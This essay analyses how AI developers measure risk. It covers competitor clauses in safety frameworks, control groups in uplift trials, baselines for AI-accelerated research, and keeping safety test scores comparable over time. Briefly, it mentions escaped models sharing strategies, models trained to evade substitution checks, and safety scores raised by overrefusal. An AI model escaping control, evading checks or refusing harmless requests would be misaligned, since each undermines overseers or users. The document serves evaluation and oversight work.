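The argument hardly works for accidents, because a person in a mental-health crisis does not look for the least protected model, as an attacker may. Suppose a careless company's chatbot has a million risky conversations a month and fails in 2% of them, which is 20,000 failures. A careful company's chatbot has ten million and fails in 0.5%, which is 50,000. If the careful company lets its failure rate rise to 2%, its failures rise to 200,000 and the total rises from 70,000 to 220,000. Those 150,000 extra failures would not have happened otherwise, even though the careless company's chatbot was already available. Williams and colleagues point out that such harms grow with the number of people exposed.

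The risks of loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, roughly add up across models when each model's risk is small. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance of at least one event is 1.99%, almost double. Several escaped models might also exchange code or strategies and become harder to contain than any one of them alone, although nobody has good evidence of how likely that is.

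### Harms that would have happened anyway

When the risk from each developer is large, the share of the danger each is responsible for can be far from an equal split, which would be between a third and a tenth with three to ten leading developers. As an artificial example, suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI decides the outcome, with a 10% chance that it is aligned well enough to prevent later disasters and a 90% chance of catastrophe.

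| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total, because the other two would probably have caused the catastrophe without it. Since the three are identical, each can correctly say that its withdrawal alone would make little difference. Yet if all three withdrew, the risk would fall by 89.28 points. Their three marginal risks add up to only 8.64 points, so more than 80 points are not attributed to any developer.

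With a lower starting risk, the effect nearly disappears. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such a system instead of 80%, the total would be 1.79% with two developers and 2.67% with three. The third would add 0.88 points, almost exactly a third of the total. A developer who claims to add very little because others would cause the same harm anyway therefore implies that the harm is close to certain. That is a reason for the developer to report the absolute level of risk, as Anthropic now promises to do.

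A developer might also join the race because it expects to lower the total risk. In the same example, if the third developer's system had a 40% chance of being well aligned, the risk would fall from 86.4% to 79.4%. A chance of about 19%, compared with its rivals' 10%, would be enough to leave the risk unchanged. This is a better argument than claiming to add little risk, because it depends on the developer being safer than its rivals and doesn't support lowering safeguards to match theirs. But developers can all believe this about themselves, and it can't be true of all of them. The example also leaves out the possibility that more competitors make everyone hurry.

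Meta's 2025 test has trouble with harms that have several sufficient causes. If two equally capable models could each enable an attack, removing just one would not prevent it, so neither counts as critical. Courts in some places have rejected this reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems would hold all of the owners liable. A developer that recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards to match a competitor might be especially exposed to liability, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

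### Risk creep and the cost of standing still

The Frontier Model Forum argues that moving baselines allow "risk creep", in which several models each add a small, apparently acceptable amount of risk and the total becomes large. The total grows faster with more developers. If one developer raised it by 1% a month, it would be about 13% higher after a year. If ten developers each did so, it would more than triple. An irresponsible developer can also shift the baseline for everybody with a single release.

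Fixed baselines prevent this, but the Forum sees two drawbacks. A developer that holds to a 2023 standard while others don't may fall behind, and the Forum doubts that companies can maintain such standards without industry-wide or international rules. A fixed baseline also doesn't reflect changes in the world, including those unrelated to AI. If a country stockpiles a new vaccine, help with making the virus it protects against may become less dangerous. If laboratory equipment becomes cheap and easy to buy, the same help may become more dangerous, even though the model's advantage over the tools of 2021 is unchanged.

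The objection about the changing world is sound, but a developer could meet it by updating the baseline's assumptions about vaccines and equipment while still excluding other companies' models. Anthropic's first policy worked roughly like this. It allowed the company to reduce protections if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not because another company had released a dangerous model. The objection about competition is harder to answer, because it concerns what a company can do and still remain competitive, whatever the baseline. Competition may explain why a company lowers its safeguards, but it is no reason to think that the risk is small.

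The Forum suggests that developers commit to safety standards as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to check. More sharing would help with the factual judgements that competitor clauses require. But the standard would still move with the industry, and a rule that only required developers to match each other would not raise it.

### The race to the bottom

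Competitor clauses can also weaken safeguards across a whole industry. Suppose four developers each face 1,000 dangerous requests, and their safeguards stop 99%, 95%, 90% and 50% of them, so that 660 requests get through in total. The three stricter developers then invoke a clause like OpenAI's, which requires them to stay more protective than the weakest. Each can lower its safeguards to just above 50%, and almost 2,000 requests then get through, about three times as many, even though the least careful developer has changed nothing. OpenAI's condition does keep a developer's safeguards stronger than its rival's, so the decline stops just above the worst safeguards already in use.

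This is a prediction about incentives, but safeguards at the leading companies did not collapse in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others, though neither was stopping. A good safety record can attract customers and staff, which partly offsets the disadvantages of strict safeguards.

Companies are also trying to remove the disadvantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that on November 30, 2026, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds that no leading developer would cross without first demonstrating adequate safeguards. One stated purpose was to keep cautious companies from being worse off commercially. If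 the thresholds were fixed and every developer had to meet them, a developer could no longer justify weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's. A single capable developer outside the agreement could still revive that justification, particularly if it published its model's weights.

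## Control groups and trend lines that move

When a safety framework sets a threshold at meaningful help with a weapon, evaluators usually measure that help with an uplift trial. Researchers recruit people with a certain level of skill, assign some to use an AI model and the rest to a control condition, give everyone the same tasks, and compare how often each group succeeds. Uplift is the ratio or difference between the two success rates, so it depends heavily on what the control group is allowed to use.

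Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, 20% with last year's model and 24% with the new one.

| Control condition | Control group's success | Success with the new model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 24% | 4.8 | 19 points |
| Last year's model | 20% | 24% | 1.2 | 4 points |

The ratios are consistent because last year's model had already multiplied success by 4, and 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. But a rule requiring stronger safeguards for any model that doubles people's success would apply to the new model only if the control group had no AI.

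*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers drop the label "human uplift study" and instead name the AI system, the outcome, the people tested and the comparison condition. Anyone who reported a 4.8-fold uplift would then have to add "compared with no AI".

### Biology trials and their control groups

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial to include laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five biology tasks without human guidance. The control group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post. The researchers blocked that group's access to all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group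 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubles the success rate. The researchers had expected about 19% of the control group to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did get further through most of the tasks, and a later analysis pooling all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, though its interval still included no effect.

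*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and solved longer problems. The control group could search the internet but not use language models, and switched to Google's plain "Web" results to avoid AI summaries. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as the control group (interval 2.6 to 6.9). The two trials had very similar control conditions, so the gap between 0.79 and 4.2 must come mostly from other differences, such as the tasks.

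Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert results. The experts worked without AI, so this doesn't show that novices with AI can match experts who also use it.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial that included both kinds of baseline. Biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 kinds of critical failure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the six people who had only the internet. The ten who used its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, ten people using the model before that, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6, though they could spread their hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview users had 35% fewer failures than Opus 4.6 users but only 23% fewer than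 Opus 4.5 users. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, an average below 1.8 failures, did not depend on any control group.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release test in which Amazon's researchers and outside specialists divided non-experts into three groups to plan hypothetical attacks. One group planned with the model from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it and then revised its work with the model's help on a second day. People without the model could use a traditional internet search engine. Specialists who didn't know which group had written each plan confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains tested, radiological weapons. Amazon used the findings to decide on safeguards. Because no group revised its plans without the model,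 some of any improvement between the two days could come from the extra day's work.

### When the control group has AI too

Keeping AI away from a control group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use a chatbot at home after a session. If a share c of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the treatment group does, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size. In the example above, if one in five people in the no-AI group used the new model, that group's success rate would be

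0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 24% = 8.8%

The measured ratio would fall from 4.8 to 2.7. This kind of contamination makes a model look less dangerous and is likely to increase as more people use AI.

The control group's use of AI probably made little difference in the laboratory trial. Only four of its 76 members reported using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged all use of AI on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They note that most participants on the written tasks were on-site staff who were paid hourly, with no bonus for good answers, and so had little reason to cheat.

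Anthropic measures uplift relative to the tools of 2023, but blocking chatbots for a control group recruited in 2026 doesn't recreate the conditions of 2023. Participants may still read web pages that AI wrote, and may have learned some biology from a chatbot before the trial. People who have come to rely on AI may also be worse at working without it than people were in 2023, which would lower the control group's results and exaggerate uplift.

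The treatment can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so their result covers a changing set of models. In a post on lessons from that trial, METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out while it ran, and that the trial took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials every six months, or even continuously, to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. It also notes that one trial has now measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Later trials can use that result as a reference if their participants and tasks are similar.

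### Developers who won't work without AI

METR had more trouble with its control condition when it studied software developers. Its first experiment, in early 2025, had 16 participants, according to Fortune. They took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

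The raw results of the second experiment suggest a modest gain. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer didn't finish any tasks in the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

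This kind of selection can make measured uplift fall while real uplift rises. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves time on 50 of them.

| | Time saved on the 50 tasks | Tasks held back | Average saving on all 100 tasks | Saving the experiment measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's AI | 50% | 30 of the 50 | 25% | 14% |
| Next year's AI | 80% | 45 of the 50 | 40% | 7% |

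Next year's AI saves much more time, so the developer is less willing to risk doing those tasks by hand, and the experiment loses the tasks on which AI helps most. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true gain. Its conversations with participants also suggested that AI was speeding them up more than it had a year earlier.

Each remedy METR is considering has a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but they show less about ordinary work. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, which would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the tasks would be less realistic than those developers choose for themselves. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but METR expects that to put off even more of AI's keenest users.

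### A doubling in the pace of research

Developers want to know how much AI speeds up technical work partly because AI could speed up its own development. Under Anthropic's policy, as the company described it in September 2026, models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably connected with automated research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that is attributable to AI.

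Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress partly with a capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model. It fits a line to the scores of its best models over time, and the slope of the line is the rate of progress. In April, Mythos Preview scored well above that line. The slope rose by an estimated factor of 1.9 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6, which came only two months before Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from the index alone whether the rate of progress had doubled. It attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded, with less confidence than before, that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

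By September, Mythos 5.1 had an index score of 162.0, compared with 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. It was still above the historical trend line, by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. Anthropic interprets the April jump as a one-time event that moved the line up, after which progress continued at its old rate.

That may well be right, but the evidence is weak, because the three recent scores lie within 2.5 points of one another and each has a confidence interval 9 to 11 points wide. A series of one-time jumps can also amount to a faster trend. If an index normally gains 10 points a year and also jumps by 10 points once a year, its average pace doubles. An analyst who drew a new line after every jump would still measure only 10 points a year.

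In METR's outside testing, Mythos 5.1's performance on a contest to train a small language model quickly was consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills relevant to AI research. But the model was below expert level on tasks that need research judgement, and METR tentatively concluded that its strengths were not enough for a drastic acceleration.

### Which pace counts as normal

A threshold of this kind needs a reference pace. If a developer keeps updating the reference, progress can speed up indefinitely without crossing the threshold. In the table, the pace of research rises by half every year.

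| Year | Pace | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | | |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |

By year 3, annual progress is more than double what it was in year 1, but it is never more than double the previous year's. Anthropic's chart keeps the trend line from before Mythos Preview, so readers can see how far newer models have moved from it. However, Anthropic also relies on the newer comparison when it concludes that it sees no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond "the current rate of progress". The phrase "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" does not include a baseline year.

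Older definitions named specific years as the baseline. In March 2025, Anthropic set a separate threshold for models that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Its policy that year explained this as fitting two years of progress, at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, into one year. In OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the highest level of AI self-improvement by bringing about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

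Stating a year keeps the reference from moving, but other problems remain. Progress might double because companies spend more on computing, even if AI researchers contribute nothing. "Generational" is also open to argument, since companies decide what to call a new generation. And a developer can observe several months of rapid progress only after they have happened, so the warning comes late.

### Progress without a control group

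The term "AI-attributable" is meant to exclude growth from extra staff or computing power. Applying it requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. There is no control group for that estimate, because no otherwise identical company is working without AI.

Comparing this year's pace with last year's is a poor substitute for a control group. Suppose the index gained 10 points last year, but would gain only 5 this year without AI because easy improvements are running out. If AI keeps the gain at 10, the trend line stays straight even though AI has doubled the pace of research. Anthropic argued in an April system card that if it detected no overall acceleration, it could be reasonably sure that AI was causing none. That holds only if progress would not otherwise have slowed, yet Anthropic assumes diminishing returns to research effort in the same system card. In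 September, it called its internal use of AI "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", and a steady trend line can hide that kind of contribution.

A straight trend line is still somewhat reassuring, because if AI only keeps progress from slowing, society has no less time to adapt than before. But Anthropic wants the threshold to give warning early in a feedback loop, when AI may already be doing much of the research even though overall progress still looks normal.

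Staff surveys can't supply the missing evidence. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that it made overall progress less than twice as fast. METR suspects the staff's estimates were too high. Anthropic has other measures of acceleration, but it redacted many of them from its public risk report and says they lag behind events. Its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rests mainly on its staff's experience of using the model, which didn't seem close to being able to replace them.

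### The case for a current baseline

A control group without AI can't show what a new release changes. If last year's model remains available, withholding the new one would lower success from 24% to 20%, not to the 5% people achieve without AI. A developer deciding whether to release the new model therefore needs a comparison with last year's. Similarly, a government that has already planned for the pace of progress since April needs the recent trend to see whether the latest model departs from it.

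The current baseline has to be what people can use. Researchers often switch off safeguards in trials to measure a model's full ability. Suppose people succeed 20% of the time with last year's model in such a trial, but only 8% of the time with the public version because it refuses so many requests. If a developer then releases the new model without safeguards and people succeed 24% of the time, their success rate has tripled. A trial that used the unrestricted old model as its control would show only a 1.2-fold uplift.

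A trial with three groups (no AI, last year's model and the new one) allows both comparisons. METR's post says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants, since most of the costs are fixed. But small differences require many more participants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 24%, researchers need about 50 people per group, while for 20% and 24% they need about 1,700. With 76 per group, as in the laboratory trial, the chance of detecting the smaller difference is about 9%. Trials of a realistic size will therefore usually find no significant uplift over last year's model, whether or not there is any, so researchers should publish every group's success rate alongside the comparison.

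## Keeping the measuring scale fixed over time

A drop in a developer's reported failure rate from 4% one year to 2% the next shows improvement in its models only if both figures measure the same thing. But developers rewrite their tests, replace the software that grades responses and change how hard they try to make a model fail. Scores can stay comparable through these changes only if evaluators prepare before they retire the old test.

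### What has to stay the same

| Kept constant | How a change can affect the score |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Harder prompts raise the failure rate |
| Scoring rule | On a safety scale from 1 to 5, counting a 3 as safe gives fewer failures than requiring a 4 |
| Judge (the person or model that applies the rule) | A new judge may miss fewer failures or raise more false alarms |
| Testing effort | A model that fails on 1% of tries has a 10% chance of failing at least once in 10 tries and a 63% chance in 100 |
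| Model settings | A model may fail more often with its reasoning switched off or with more randomness in its responses |
| Surrounding safeguards | Filters and standing instructions prevent some failures |

The last row can matter even within one release. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where it has standing safety instructions, than it did without those instructions.

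*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates, which measure the share of harmful requests on which an attacker gets a model to comply. The quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

An earlier study that the paper examines did not meet the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The researchers sampled 392 responses to each prompt for the new attack and picked the most promising one, but took only one response to each prompt for the older attack. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. Testing more prompts would have narrowed the error bars but would not have made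 the two figures comparable.

The second condition can fail even with a fairly accurate judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. Yet the measured compliance rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The researchers therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

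Poorly chosen prompts can also distort a measurement. Another study used ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules. A model that became more willing to answer the harmless prompts would have received a worse safety score.

### Frozen models and reruns

The simplest way to check whether a test has changed is to keep one old model unchanged and include it in every run. If it failed on 4% of prompts last year and fails on 6% now, something in the test has changed, because the model is the same. This baseline stays fixed, unlike AILuminate's reference, which can change whenever a better small model appears.

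Open-weight models are the safest choice because anyone who has kept the files can run them years later. A company can alter a model behind an online service without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested a way to detect this by collecting new responses from 16 online services on 500 chosen prompts each and comparing them with saved ones. The comparison correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They don't claim it would catch a model trained to evade the check.

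Rerunning one frozen model can show that a test has changed, but evaluators need to rerun several old models to see how the change affects each of them. Anthropic did this in June 2026 after finding a fault in a capability test that measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Earlier runs had used different processors, which affected the measured speed. On a single type of processor, the measured speedup rose from 42 to 61 times for Mythos Preview and from 22 to 36 times for Sonnet 4.6, but stayed at about 16 times for Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 scored 70 times, a 64% improvement over Mythos Preview's published result but a 14% improvement over its rerun.

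METR (2026) reran old models when it replaced its test of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and changed the testing software. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old test and 59 times as long on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Anyone who compared old models' scores on the old test with new models' scores on the new test would have mistaken part of the difference between the tests for progress.

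### A worked example of linking

A developer has often run only one older model on both the old and the new test. Suppose model X fails on 10% of prompts in the old test and 25% in the new one. Its successor, model Y, has been run only on the new test and fails on 20%. X's results show that the new test is harder, so comparing Y's 20% with X's original 10% would wrongly suggest that safety has got worse.

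Linking estimates how Y would have done on the old test. It works best with odds, the number of failures per safe response.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% (odds of 1 to 9) | 25% (odds of 1 to 3) |
| Model Y | About 7.7% (odds of 1 to 12), estimated | 20% (odds of 1 to 4) |

The new test tripled X's odds of failure. If it did the same to Y's, Y's odds on the old test would be a third of 1 to 4, which is 1 to 12, or one failure in 13 responses. In logarithms, the shift is a subtraction:

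log-odds of Y on the old test = −1.386 − 1.099 = −2.485

Here −1.386 is Y's log-odds of failure on the new test, and 1.099 is the increase in X's log-odds. Subtracting 15 percentage points from Y's failure rate instead would give 5%, but it would give a model with a 12% failure rate on the new test an impossible −3%.

The answer depends on the new test being harder for both models by the same amount, which may not be true. If the new test adds prompts in Swahili and X had little safety training in that language, X's odds may have risen much more than Y's.

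| Increase in Y's odds from the old test to the new one | Y's estimated failure rate on the old test |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 14.3% |
| 2.25 times | 10% |
| 3 times (same as X) | 7.7% |
| 6 times | 4% |

Y did better than X on the old test's prompts only if the new test multiplied Y's odds by more than 2.25. Chance adds uncertainty even if the assumption is exactly right. With 1,000 prompts in each test, the 95% confidence interval around 7.7% runs from about 5.8% to 10.1%.

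If several models have taken both the old and new tests, an evaluator can check the assumption by plotting the models' new scores against their old ones. If every model shifts by the same amount, the points lie along a line with a slope of 1. Costa (2026) tried this on capability tests in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Seven models appeared in both of METR's sets of time horizons, and the slope was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The gaps between models were wider on the new test, so no single shift could convert the scores.

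For six models that took two versions of the MMLU knowledge test, the slope was 0.98 on the log-odds scale but 1.31 in plain percentages. This supports using log-odds, although six models are weak evidence. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, and recommends choosing them from across the old range of scores. With only one shared model, an evaluator can't check the assumption.

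### Anchor questions and private questions

Two editions of a test can also be linked by shared questions instead of shared models. If 200 prompts, called anchors, appear in both editions, a new model's results on them can be compared directly with those of a model that has since been withdrawn. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that linking through shared test-takers is easier for AI than for people, because the same models can answer every question. This is true only while those models remain available.

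A good anchor has to work the same way for every group of models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) needed prompts that were equally difficult in ten languages. They started with 315 harmful requests and dropped those that models handled safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because such prompts do little to distinguish between models. From the rest they kept the 40 whose difficulty differed least between English and the other languages. Other prompts were harder in some languages even for equally robust models, so using them as anchors would have distorted the comparison. Someone linking tests from two different years could screen prompts the same way, by comparing their difficulty for older and newer models.

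Anchors stay in use longer than other questions, so they are especially likely to end up in training data. Keeping them private helps, but testing a model through its developer's online service sends them to the developer's computers. An evaluator should therefore also hold back a reserve of similar questions. Suppose earlier models failed on about 6% of both the anchors and the reserve. If a new model fails on 2% of the anchors but 6% of the reserve, it has probably learned the anchors. The evaluator can then retire the exposed anchors and replace them with questions from the reserve.

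### When the judge changes

Replacing an automatic judge can make a model look more or less safe even when its responses haven't changed. Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts. If the old judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and misses 20% of unsafe ones, the measured failure rate is 4.95%. If the new judge wrongly flags 3% and misses 5%, the measured rate for the same responses is 7.6%, about half again as high.

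Evaluators can avoid this by saving every response and having both judges grade the same ones. This works even when the old model is no longer available. People should then label a sample of the responses, which shows how often each judge makes each kind of error. Reversing the earlier formula for grader errors, with f for a judge's false-alarm rate and m for the share of failures it misses, gives the corrected failure rate:

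p = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the new judge, that is (7.6% − 3%) / 0.92 = 5%.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, against human labels on 300 responses and found 93% to 97% agreement on whether a response was safe. They also compared it with models from two other companies on 9,450 responses. But a judge can agree with humans on most responses and still miss many of the rare unsafe ones. If 5% of the 300 responses were unsafe, there would be only 15 from which to estimate the judge's miss rate. A better sample would include extra responses that either judge flagged, weighted to correct for their over-representation.

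### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who had sat different exams. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker at the same time. In a safety test, the questions are prompts and a safe response is the right answer. The usual formula is

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level of safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A model whose level equals the prompt's difficulty responds safely half the time. With a set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used for pairwise votes, with a prompt in place of the rival model.

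Because each prompt has its own difficulty, two models can take different prompts and still get scores on one scale, if enough other models or prompts connect them. But as with Bradley–Terry ratings, only the difference between a model's ability θ and a prompt's difficulty b matters, so somebody has to choose the scale's zero point. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every θ and b while halving every discrimination a gives the same predictions.

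*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to general capability, treating each whole benchmark as one question. This work became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the starting point and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic uses its own version of the index to look for faster progress, and sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

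An anchor keeps one model's score constant, but other models' scores still change. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and results. It published a score of 161.29 for Mythos 5 in June 2026, but by September that score had fallen to 159.46. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 in September, 2.52 points ahead of Mythos 5. Comparing it with Mythos 5's June score would have shown a lead of only 0.69. Anthropic warns that new values don't exactly match old ones and says that the shifts are well within its error bars, as this one was. The anchors may change too, since Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that it may revisit its two calibration points.

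Evaluators can keep past scores from changing by holding question difficulties constant. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks what AI services cost for a given quality, first estimates the difficulty of a set of anchor benchmarks and then keeps those values, so that newer benchmarks with few results can't distort the scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also holds question difficulties fixed when it estimates each model's capability. However, early mistakes then stay in the scale. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models yet do well on them. Publishing the original and recalculated scores side by side would let readers see both the stable series and the correction.

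Fixing the scale doesn't give its units a meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the Epoch index has no link to an outside quantity, whereas METR's horizons are measured in minutes and hours of human work.

### Safety tests on a common scale

Researchers have recently begun to apply item response theory to safety. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) fits a separate scale to each of six safety benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated safety levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper presents this spread as detail that the raw scores hide. Much of it is also visible in failure rates, since scores of 95.7% and 99.9% look close but mean 43 failures and 1 failure per thousand prompts.

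Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks with up to 192 models and concluded that no single safety scale fits them all. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, together explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise some safety scores by making a model refuse more often. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that one factor dominated, but their main test contained only harmful requests. A developer tracking safety over time should therefore keep a separate scale for each kind of failure.

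These are one-off calibrations, and item response theory doesn't by itself provide a fixed baseline. In the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, zero is roughly the level of a typical model in the group tested. Repeating the calculation with a safer group would lower an unchanged model's score. To track safety from year to year, evaluators would have to keep the difficulties of some prompts fixed.

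### How fixed tests wear out

A frozen test becomes less useful over time, even if its questions never leak. In June 2026, Mythos 5 exceeded the highest human thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and the company stopped running those tasks for Mythos 5.1. Anchor questions have the same weakness. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a reusable set of anchors from prompts that at least one model in a reference group handles inconsistently. It warns that these anchors may provide little information about a future model outside the group's range, and proposes generating new prompts near the limits of that model's safety.

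Old models also become unavailable or hard to retest. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. METR also left out models that had not been close to the most capable of their time.

A fixed test also can't cover dangers its designers didn't anticipate. A set of chatbot prompts from 2023 is weak evidence of whether an agent will delete a customer's files. Linking its scores to those of an agent test won't help, because the two tests measure different kinds of failure. It is better to start a new series for agents and continue the old one as long as people use chatbots.

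### Replacing a test

When evaluators replace a test, they can keep scores comparable over time by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while. They should start while models still fail often enough to measure. If the models fail on only one or two prompts out of 1,000, a single extra failure can double the estimated odds of failure.

1. Choose the new prompts without using either model's past failures, include some anchors from the old test, and hold back a private reserve.
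2. Select shared models from several developers, ranging from the least safe to the safest. About 25 would be enough to test the link properly, and some should have open weights so that they remain available.
3. Run every shared model on both tests, with the same settings, safeguards and number of tries, and save all the responses.
4. Change the judge and the testing software separately from the prompts. METR ran five models on its old tasks with both its old and new software, and found that two of them did significantly better with the old.
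5. Plot the new log-odds against the old. If the slope is close to 1, publish the shift with its confidence interval. If it isn't, publish the two series separately.
6. Report both scores for the next few releases, give each test a version number, and keep the original figures available when correcting them.

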